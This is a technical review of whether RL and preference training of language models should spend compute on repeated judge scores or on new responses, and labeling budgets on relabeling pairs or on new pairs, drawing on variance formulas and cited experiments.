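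Survey statisticians have long used the same square root. To estimate a region's average income, they can visit more villages, which adds travel costs, or interview more households in each village. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, derives the best number of elements (here, households) to sample per cluster (village). In one example, adding a cluster costs ten times as much as adding an element, and the variance within clusters is about 1.4 times the variance between them. The best number is then √(1.4 × 10), or about 3.7 elements per cluster. If the formula gives less than 1, the notes recommend sampling one element per cluster, which for a judge means scoring each response once.

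*Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* (Mathiassen and Bolin, 2011) applied the idea to measuring people's exposure to hazards at work. In 135 of its 225 invented scenarios, the best plan was to measure as many people as possible once each. Repeated measurements helped most when recruiting was expensive and exposure varied much less between people than within each person. With constant prices, the best number of repeats doesn't depend on the total budget, so a developer could estimate it in a small pilot and use it in a much larger run, as long as the policy and the judge behave similarly in both.

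Psychologists face the same choice when they decide whether to lengthen a test or recruit more participants. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, turned the formula into a rule that is easier to apply. A test's length is most efficient when its reliability equals the share of the cost not spent on testing. In a one-hour experiment with a ten-minute test, testing takes 17% of the time, so the efficient reliability is 0.83. If the actual reliability is lower, the researcher should lengthen the test and recruit fewer people.

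For a judge, this means that scoring's share of the compute should equal call noise's share of the variance in scores within a group. If noise accounts for 40% of the variance and scoring for 10% of the compute, more scores per response would help. If the percentages are reversed, the developer should take fewer scores, or keep to one.

Ellis's rule also casts doubt on fixed standards of consistency, because the efficient reliability depends on how much of the compute goes to scoring. Patel and colleagues conjecture that a judge is consistent enough for stable training when Kendall's W, which measures agreement between its repeated rankings, is at least 0.9. With their 16 calls, a W of 0.9 corresponds to an average correlation between calls of about 0.89. That reliability is efficient only when scoring takes about 11% of the compute. When scoring takes half, the efficient reliability is 0.5,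 and a single call to their judge already exceeded that, at about 0.59.

That reliability implies that W is about 0.7 times V, since 0.41/0.59 is roughly 0.7. A second score would then be worth more than a second response at equal cost if a response cost more than about three times as much as a score. Sixteen scores per response would be better than one only if a response cost more than 23 times as much as a score.

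### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out biases such as overrating long answers, which neither another score nor another response corrects. Persistent errors that follow no pattern belong in V because each new response has its own, and they lower the best number of scores per response. Suppose the variance of true quality is 1, the persistent variance is 1 and the call variance is 4, and a response costs four times as much as a score. The best number of scores per response is then three, whereas ignoring the persistent error would give four.

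Scores after the first may also cost less. Lail and Markham's prices for eight verdicts in one request imply that reading the response makes up about 43% of the cost of a single verdict. The developer pays for that reading once per response, so its cost belongs in g. Suppose a response costs the same as one full judge call and W equals V. Scoring once is then best if every score costs the same, but if the scores share one reading, adding a second saves about 4%.

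The time added by extra scores also depends on the hardware. If the judge runs on its own machines, which would otherwise sit idle while the policy generates text, extra scores add no time until the judge becomes the bottleneck. If both models share the same machines, as in Patel and colleagues' experiments, every extra score delays the next step. Whether a second score is worth more than a second response may therefore depend on whether the developer measures computation or time.

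If every group has the same mix of true differences and noise, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation only rescales the update and does not change the best number of scores per response.

The division matters when some groups contain no differences in quality. Take the earlier example in which half the prompts have a quality variance of 1, the other half have 0, and the call variance is 1 throughout. Let a response cost nine times as much as a score. The best number of scores is three with the division and four without it, because without it, averaging also shrinks the updates from the groups that have nothing to teach. For equal precision relative to the expected push, the compute compares as follows:

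| Advantage formula | One score | Best number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| With the division | 1.00 | 0.80 (three scores) |
| Without the division | 0.75 | 0.49 (four scores) |

In this example, dropping the division saves more compute than adding two extra scores per response, and doing both saves about half the compute. The example assumes large groups and a batch in which half the prompts are useless, so the numbers will differ in practice.

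A more precise update helps only when noise limits training. In a very large batch, the update may already be precise enough that neither more scores nor more responses would noticeably improve the policy by reducing noise. A new response could still provide a correct answer that the group lacked, a benefit that V does not capture.

### Training with up to 32 scores per response

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 8, 16 or 32 judge scores per response, using the same judge as in their other experiments. They compared MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean score, with two versions of ODRPO, their method of splitting scores into thresholds. Each step covered 64 prompts with eight responses each, so the number of judge calls per step rose from 512 with one score per response to 16,384 with 32.

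On AlpacaEval, MaxRL beat the initial policy 53.2% of the time with one score per response and 54.6% with 16, its best result. With 32 scores it did slightly worse. The two ODRPO versions reached 56.9% and 57.2% with one score per response.

MaxRL was a weak baseline, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for changing the formula instead of collecting more scores. Ordinary GRPO also reached 56.9% with a single score in the same paper's main experiment. Much of the gap between MaxRL and ODRPO may therefore come from a problem with MaxRL that has little to do with noisy scores, such as its much smaller advantages. GRPO with sixteen scores would have been a more informative comparison.

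Repeated scoring may also have helped ODRPO. With Gini-median weights, its win rate rose from 57.2% with one score to 59.8% with 32, a gain of 2.6 points compared with MaxRL's 1.4. If that gain is real, repeated scoring and ODRPO complement each other. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. MaxRL's gain could easily be chance, and ODRPO's is only slightly less likely to be.

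Another limitation is that the training program used the most frequent of the repeated scores, not their mean. The most frequent score ignores occasional stray values but, like judging at temperature 0, can hide a difference in expected scores. If two responses have the same most probable score, scoring them more often makes them more likely to tie. Averaging might have done better. The formula for k* applies to means, so these runs don't test it.

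Using the most frequent score also affects the training rewards that Patel and colleagues report. MaxRL's final reward rose from 7.93 with one score to 8.32 with eight, but part of that rise could occur without any improvement in the policy. For example, a response that gets a 9 on 80% of calls and a 2 on the rest averages 7.6 when scored once, while the most frequent of many scores is almost always 9.

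Gemini 3 Flash judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. It comes from a different developer than the training judge, which makes shared errors less likely, but both models may still overrate responses with some of the same faults. AlpacaEval also adjusts the win rate for response length, which removes one obvious source of shared error.

The runs with one score and those with sixteen did not use equal compute either. All runs made one pass through the same prompts, so those with more scores used more compute. For a given number of scores, ODRPO took no longer per step than MaxRL. With one score per response, a step took about 31 seconds with GRPO and 30 with ODRPO.

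According to the formula, scoring each response sixteen times with this judge should make an update about as precise as increasing the number of responses per prompt from eight to 13 (62% more). A run with 13 responses per prompt and one score each would have shown which option was the better use of compute. Extra scores may have taken fairly little compute in this setup, since the judge wrote fewer than 20 tokens per verdict while responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

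### Finishing the same reasoning several times

The score of a response can be noisy even when the scorer makes no mistakes. A policy may reason badly about a mathematics problem and then guess the right answer, or reason well and slip at the end. Checking the same answer again would return the same result. To measure how good the reasoning was, the training program has to let the policy generate a new ending from the same reasoning.

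In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA cut off each response after 90% of its reasoning and had the policy complete it eight times. They then replaced the original score with the average score of the eight continuations. Because each continuation is short, this only about doubles the compute for generating responses.

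They first measured how much the outcome depends on luck. When short responses to hard problems had reached the right answer, continuations from the 90% point were right only 74% of the time on average. For a response with that success rate, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.44, and averaging eight outcomes reduces it to 0.16. Continuations of incorrect responses were also often correct. Both mismatches were largest for short responses.

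The table shows results for Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, on three years of the AIME mathematics contest. All runs used 128 prompts per step, and those in the first five rows used 16 responses per prompt. "One continuation" means ordinary GRPO, which uses the original score.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 continuation (GRPO) | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
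| 2 continuations | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 continuations | 92.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| 8 continuations | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| 16 continuations | 91.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| GRPO with 128 responses per prompt | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The last row is the closest to a direct comparison between repeated scores and new responses. Generating 128 responses per prompt used eight times as much compute per step as ordinary GRPO and made no clear difference. Generating eight continuations of each of 16 responses also gave 128 final answers per prompt, but it used only about twice the generation compute of ordinary GRPO and raised the average by three points.

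But each contest has only 30 problems, so the gain of 3.9 points on AIME 2026 is little more than one problem. Qian and colleagues also selected the checkpoint to report for each policy by its total accuracy on the same three contests. If eight checkpoints were equally good and each one's average accuracy had a random error of one point, picking the best would add about 1.4 points. This selection raises every row, but it raises the results of a method more if they vary more between checkpoints.

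The training data also differed. If a response had a wrong final answer but its continuations scored well enough to give it a positive advantage, the program replaced it with one of the correct continuations. The policy then trained on a correct response that ordinary GRPO would not have had. Qian and colleagues say this replacement helped, but do not report accuracy without it. Some of the gain therefore comes from better examples, though less noisy scores may also contribute.

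Replacement also makes the change from one continuation to two hard to interpret, because the new method applies only with two or more. The rows with 2 to 16 continuations differ only in the number of continuations per response. Their averages are within a point of each other, so they provide little evidence that eight continuations are better than two.

The position of the cut has a clearer effect. Cutting at 99% of the reasoning gave an average of 91.4%, probably because the answer is often already there and every continuation repeats it, much like calling a deterministic judge again. Cutting at 25% or earlier made the policy worse than before training. Continuations from an early cut mostly measure how hard the problem is. That difficulty is the same for every response in the group, so mainly noise remains after GRPO subtracts the mean. In the formula, an early cut shrinks V and leaves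 W large, and no practical number of continuations makes up for this. Cuts at 50% and 75% worked almost as well as 90%, but their continuations take more compute.

The gains were smaller for Qwen3-30B on the same contests and for both models on programming problems, averaging one to two points over GRPO. The baseline with 128 responses did worse than ordinary GRPO in three of the four comparisons, despite using eight times the compute. That would be odd if noisy updates were limiting training. It suggests that the results contain a good deal of chance variation, or that the training settings did not suit such large groups. Using the extra compute for more prompts or more steps might have made a stronger baseline.

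Double-rollout training reached its best accuracy after 16 to 30 steps, compared with 30 to 45 for GRPO. Each of its steps takes about twice the generation compute, so it used less total generation compute than GRPO to reach its best accuracy in two settings and more in the other two. The checker in these experiments was nearly perfect. Qian and colleagues leave training on human preferences, where the scorer itself is noisy, to later work.

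### Feedback that already exists

Sometimes the extra scores are already in the data. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit. On average, 5.3 people answered each request in the data, each naming different titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, treats each person's reply as a separate training example and rewards the model only for titles in that reply. A good list can therefore score well or badly depending on whose reply it is compared with.

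For a 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, this choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of groups, all eight lists got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them. Checking each list against everybody's replies reduced that share to 12%. Matching a few more titles takes almost no compute, so j is close to zero and, under the formula, it is best to use every reply.

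In the cleanest test, Li and colleagues kept Rank-GRPO's objective, computed the advantages separately for each person's reply and averaged them. This leaves the expected update unchanged but removes the variation from choosing one reply. Over three seeds, averaging added 0.93 points to the share of the titles people named that appeared in the model's list of 20. That share started at about 21% in one of the runs.

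Their recommended method also rewards any title that at least one person named, and it samples each request equally often instead of once per reply. On three datasets, it reached the accuracy of 2,000 ordinary training steps in 25% to 53% as many steps, though each step was 4% to 11% slower. Noise reduction explains only part of these savings, because the method also counts a title named once as much as one named by everyone and stops giving popular requests extra weight. With longer training, Rank-GRPO mostly caught up, as expected if noise mainly slows learning, which is what Rad and colleagues argue for imperfect checkers.

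The argument that extra responses cancel noise assumes that each response gets an independent error. In Rank-GRPO, all the lists in a group were scored against the same person's reply, so they shared the noise in that reply, and doubling the number of lists per request did not help. A judge that grades a whole group in a single call could also break the assumption, for example by applying an unusually strict standard to one style of answer on that call. Extra responses in the group would then cancel less of the noise than the formula predicts, and repeated calls would be worth more.

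Li and colleagues also varied how many people's replies went into the average. When they scaled the advantages over the whole batch, accuracy rose in proportion to the noise removed as they went from one reply to two, four and then all of them, for a total gain of 1.4 points. This steady rise disappeared when they used GRPO's division within each group. In their main comparison, though, averaging over all the replies gained 1.4 points even with that division. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the choice of scaling is worth testing alongside the number of scores.

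### An experiment at equal compute

A decisive experiment would keep the judge, prompts and total compute fixed, and vary only how many scores each response gets. It should average the scores and be repeated with two judges for which the formula gives opposite predictions. In the table's example, generating a response takes four times as much compute as scoring it, and each prompt gets eight responses. The last two columns show the predicted variance of the update relative to using one score per response.

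| Scores per response | Prompts per step | Judge calls per step | Noisy judge (W = 4V) | Steady judge (W = V/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 512 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 53 | 848 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 40 | 1,280 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 27 | 1,728 | 0.72 | 1.98 |

If the formula is right, scoring each response four times should train the better policy when the judge is noisy, and scoring it once should do so when the judge is steady. Patel and colleagues' judge would be a poor choice for this experiment. Given the compute that responses and scores take here, the formula predicts that a second score from that judge would save only about 5% of the compute, which ordinary variation between training runs would hide.

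The developer should measure V and W on the policy's own responses before training and again near the end, because responses tend to become more alike during training. Each row also needs its own learning-rate search, since a less noisy update can support larger steps. Otherwise the experiment might only show which row suited the default learning rate. A second set of runs without the division by the group's standard deviation, at one and four scores, would show whether that change, which takes less compute, makes the extra scores unnecessary.

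The final comparison should use several seeds per row and prompts that were not used to select the checkpoint. Experts should compare at least some of the outputs, because another model could give higher scores to a policy that has learned the judge's errors more thoroughly. The developer should also record each run's machine time so that the rows can be compared by hours as well as by number of calls.

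## Whether to label a preference pair again or label a new pair

Reward-model training and DPO use a stored set of preference pairs. A developer can pay for a second label on a pair whose first label may be wrong, or for a first label on a new pair. This resembles the choice in online training between scoring a response again and generating a new one, except that each stored label is used many times during training.

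### What wrong labels do

Suppose that a label without mistakes would favour response A over response B with probability p, and that a mistake reverses each label with probability e. A stored label then favours A either because the labeller preferred A and made no mistake, or because the labeller preferred B and did:

observed preference probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Reward models and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second, ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows the effect of a 20% flip rate.

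| True preference for A | Observed preference | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better response still gets the higher learned reward as long as e is below one half, but every difference shrinks towards zero, and the largest differences shrink most. Even if everyone preferred A, the learned difference could not exceed 1.39.

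Online training draws new random errors at every step, but a stored wrong label repeats the same error on every pass through the data, so more passes cannot average it out. If a reward model memorises the wrong label, the error persists for every policy trained on that reward model.

DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the stored label. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly with 90% confidence, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. If one label in ten is wrong, nine correct labels and one wrong label on similar pairs cancel, and the policy gets no more confident.

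### 30,000 pairs or 10,000 pairs

If each label is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove in *Provably Robust DPO* that the error of a noise-corrected version of DPO is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where n is the number of pairs and d the number of policy parameters. The bound is the same for n noisy pairs as for n(1 − 2e)² perfectly labeled pairs, so n(1 − 2e)² can serve as a measure of information for comparing the two options. By this measure, the 30,000 pairs are equivalent to 30,000 × 0.4² = 4,800 perfectly labeled pairs, and the 10,000 pairs are equivalent to 10,000 × 0.568² = 3,226.

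If new pairs cost nothing to produce, labeling them is worth about 50% more than relabeling existing pairs. But if producing a pair costs as much as two labels, the budget for 10,000 pairs with three labels each would cover only 16,667 pairs with one label, worth 2,667. The two options break even when a pair costs about as much as one label. The break-even cost rises with label accuracy, because a vote has fewer errors to correct.

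| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Break-even cost of producing a pair, in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.7 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 4.1 |

Real judges repeat many of their errors when they label a pair again, which favours labelling new pairs. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, one judge was right about 70% of the time, and taking the majority of three labels raised its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. With that gain, labelling each pair three times would be worthwhile only if producing a pair cost more than six times as much as labelling it once.

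A human label usually costs much more than generating the two responses it compares. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of annotating a pair at $0.10 to $0.70. With a model judge that writes short verdicts, generating the pair can cost more than labelling it, but labelling the same pair again can repeat the judge's errors.

### Earlier work on relabelling

Researchers studied this trade-off in ordinary classification before DPO existed. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) randomly flipped some labels in 12 datasets and trained decision trees on the noisy data. On a mushroom dataset whose labels were right 60% of the time, relabelling 100 examples beat labelling new ones, even though new examples were free. When the labels were 80% accurate and there were only 50 examples, labelling new ones was better. The results differ because adding examples helps a great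 deal when there are few of them, while cleaner labels help more once the learning curve flattens.

When an example cost as much as three labels and labels were 60% accurate, five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. By the information measure, the five-label plan also gives two-thirds more information for the same money. But Sheng and colleagues drew every error independently, which is the most favourable case for voting.

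*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) used labels from real annotators to compare 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times, on four language tasks with three models. The 12,000 examples labelled once always gave better results. For detecting offensive language, average scores were 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they were 58.7 and 56.9. Replacing the 12,000 single labels with the best available labels raised these scores only to 82.0 and 59.6, so label noise did little harm.

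### How much the measure matters

The break-even cost of one label depends on the information measure as well as the data. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives a bound that favours one label per example when labellers are at least 82.5% accurate and examples are almost free. For single labels, this bound grows as 1/(1 − 2e)² instead of 1/(1 − 2e), so it penalises noise more heavily. At 70% accuracy, it favours three labels per example even if examples cost nothing.

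Their experiments suggest that this penalty is too heavy. Single labels also did best when labellers were much less accurate, including in a test where only a fifth of the simulated labellers were reliable and the rest guessed. This result depended on their training method, which estimates each labeller's reliability by comparing the labels with the model's predictions. With a standard method that lacks this step, accuracy improved as the number of labels per example rose from one to five.

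Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, reach a different result by keeping every vote as a separate training example. If the model correctly describes how labels arise, the variance of its estimates is inversely proportional to the total number of votes. Then 10,000 pairs with three votes each are as good as 30,000 with one, and relabelling is better if new pairs cost anything to produce. If the votes are combined into a majority label, the variance falls only with the square root of the number of votes per example, so four votes halve it instead of quartering it.

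If the model's assumption about how labels arise is wrong, the ranking reverses, because majority votes still improve results at their slower rate while extra separate votes on the same examples add little. These results apply to large datasets and simple linear models, and ten pairs labelled 3,000 times each would not be enough to train a useful reward model. Still, at the same 70% accuracy, the break-even cost can range from zero to about the cost of one label, depending on the measure and on whether the developer keeps the separate votes.

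### Relabelling only some pairs

A developer can also label everything once and then relabel the most doubtful examples. Sheng and colleagues found that average accuracy was 79.5% when they chose examples by combining the votes so far with a model's uncertainty, and 73.7% when they relabelled all examples equally. Choosing the examples with the most mixed votes did worse in the long run, because it used most of the labels on a few contested examples and never returned to those where all the early votes were wrong.

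Chen, Yu and Bowman labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest training loss. They stopped training this first model early, before it could memorise the wrong labels. Relabelling raised the average score by 0.1 points on offensive language and 0.4 on sentence inference, compared with labelling 12,000 examples once each.

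The labeling budget can also be spent on choosing better pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having annotators pick the best of a larger number of responses, N, for each comparison when human labels are scarce, and using a smaller N with more comparisons when labels are cheap. The paper says that finding the best response takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs N − 1 comparisons in total, or seven labels instead of three when N = 8.

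### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues change the DPO loss so that flipped labels cancel on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the stored order − e × loss for the reverse order] / (1 − 2e)

At a 20% flip rate, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the second loss instead of subtracting it, which trains the policy to be only 80% confident in the stored order. The corrected loss removes this bias but does not restore the information lost to flipped labels. Under the bound, training at a 30% flip rate still needs 6.25 times as many pairs as training with perfect labels.

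The corrected loss has another weakness. It equals the ordinary DPO loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the policy's reward margin for the stored order, so for a pair with a single label it keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Similar pairs with opposite labels normally limit the margin, but a policy that can memorise individual pairs may become extremely confident in wrong labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that the correction beat DPO and conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested both corrections with up to 30% of safety labels flipped. They slowed the decline in performance, but it still fell noticeably at high flip rates. The strongest existing method in that test was Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which reweights pairs instead of assuming a single flip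 rate. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a flipped pair still has some influence on Dr. DPO, however strongly the model disagrees with its label.

The flips in *CompassDPO* were random. Human labellers and judges are more likely to make the same mistake on similar pairs, and a single flip rate does not describe that.

### Keeping the votes or dropping split pairs

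Three labels contain more information than their majority vote. If each label is right 70% of the time, all three agree on 37% of pairs, and the label they agree on is right 93% of the time. The other 63% of pairs split two to one, and the majority is right on 70% of those, the same accuracy as a single label. The table applies the earlier measure to several ways of using the votes.

| Data | Worth in perfect labels |
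|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, three votes, split pairs dropped | 2,700 |
| 10,000 pairs, majority vote | 3,230 |
| 10,000 pairs, weighted by vote margin | 3,640 |
| 30,000 pairs, one vote | 4,800 |

Dropping split pairs discards 6,300 pairs whose labels are as good as any single label. Weighting by the margin gives a unanimous pair three times the weight of a split one, which recovers some of the information a majority vote loses.

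*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) builds a similar weight into DPO. If a share q of the votes favours the first response, the method multiplies the reward margin in the loss by 2q − 1, so an evenly split pair has no effect. Conservative DPO can also use q as a soft label, but it trains the policy to rate evenly split responses as equal. With soft labels simulated by a language model, the geometric method beat training on binary labels, and it gained most where the soft labels were only moderately confident.

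A soft label can come from a single call to the judge. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) also suggests asking the judge for a numerical preference or reading the probabilities it assigns to each verdict.

These experiments vary the loss or the amount of noise more than the number of labels. For example, a simulation in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) averages five votes for every pair, so it doesn't show whether one vote on five times as many pairs would be better. The comparison by Chen, Yu and Bowman is closer to what a developer needs, although it used classification tasks.

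For some datasets, extra votes would change very little. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt 1,220 preference pairs using annotations from other language-model judges. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. Another judge's vote would therefore rarely reverse a pair, but this is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the judges may share mistakes.

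*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the best argument for quality over quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Random label flips can't easily explain the small gain from the uncurated pairs, because even at 70% accuracy, 12 million pairs would be worth 1.9 million perfect labels. The uncurated pairs probably contained systematic errors or little new information. Curation used human checks and selected which pairs to keep, so its success doesn't imply that three votes from the same judge would work as well.

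### When people really disagree

All of this assumes that one response is better and that dissenting votes are mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several human labels per pair. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators favored different responses and had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

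| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. Most of the other disagreements come from taste or from different readings of the request, and more votes would not settle them.

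Majority voting hides disagreement between users. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. A reward model trained on single labels from random users learns a reward difference of 0.41 in favour of the short answer, which correctly represents the 60/40 split. If each label is instead the majority of nine votes, the short answer wins 73% of the time and the learned difference rises to 1.01. With 101 votes it is almost 4, as if nearly all users preferred the short answer.

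Zhang and colleagues observed this with a reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when most called it a tie. Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem, because a model that gives each response a single reward cannot distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that are each strongly preferred by some annotators. They therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards, which were better at recognising pairs that annotators disagreed on.

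Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree also removes information the reward model needs. The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it learns less about the questions of length and format that divide annotators. The policy will still have to choose a length, and the reward model will score the result by extrapolating from pairs where the choice was easy.

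### Evidence that would settle the choice

A developer can estimate most of what they need to know from a pilot in which, for example, three people or three different judges each label the same 1,000 pairs. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, two labels agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is the accuracy of one label, so 58% agreement implies 70% accuracy. Shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy, and real differences in taste lower agreement, so experts should also check a few hundred pairs.

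Each labeller should see some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, to separate mistakes from differences in taste. Labellers who contradict their own earlier choices are making mistakes or have no strong preference. If labellers repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, they probably want different things, and the developer then has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

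The developer can measure the learning curve without collecting extra labels by training one reward model on 10,000 pairs with single labels and another on 30,000, then testing both on pairs that experts have labelled. If the model trained on more pairs is clearly better, new pairs are still valuable. If the two models are about equal and the pilot showed many random errors, relabelling is more promising.

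A developer can test directly whether to relabel pairs or label new ones by comparing three datasets of equal total cost, including the cost of generating the pairs: many pairs with one label each, fewer pairs with three labels each combined by majority vote, and the same smaller set with every vote kept. Each dataset needs several training runs. The developer should also train a policy on each dataset, because higher accuracy on stored pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy.
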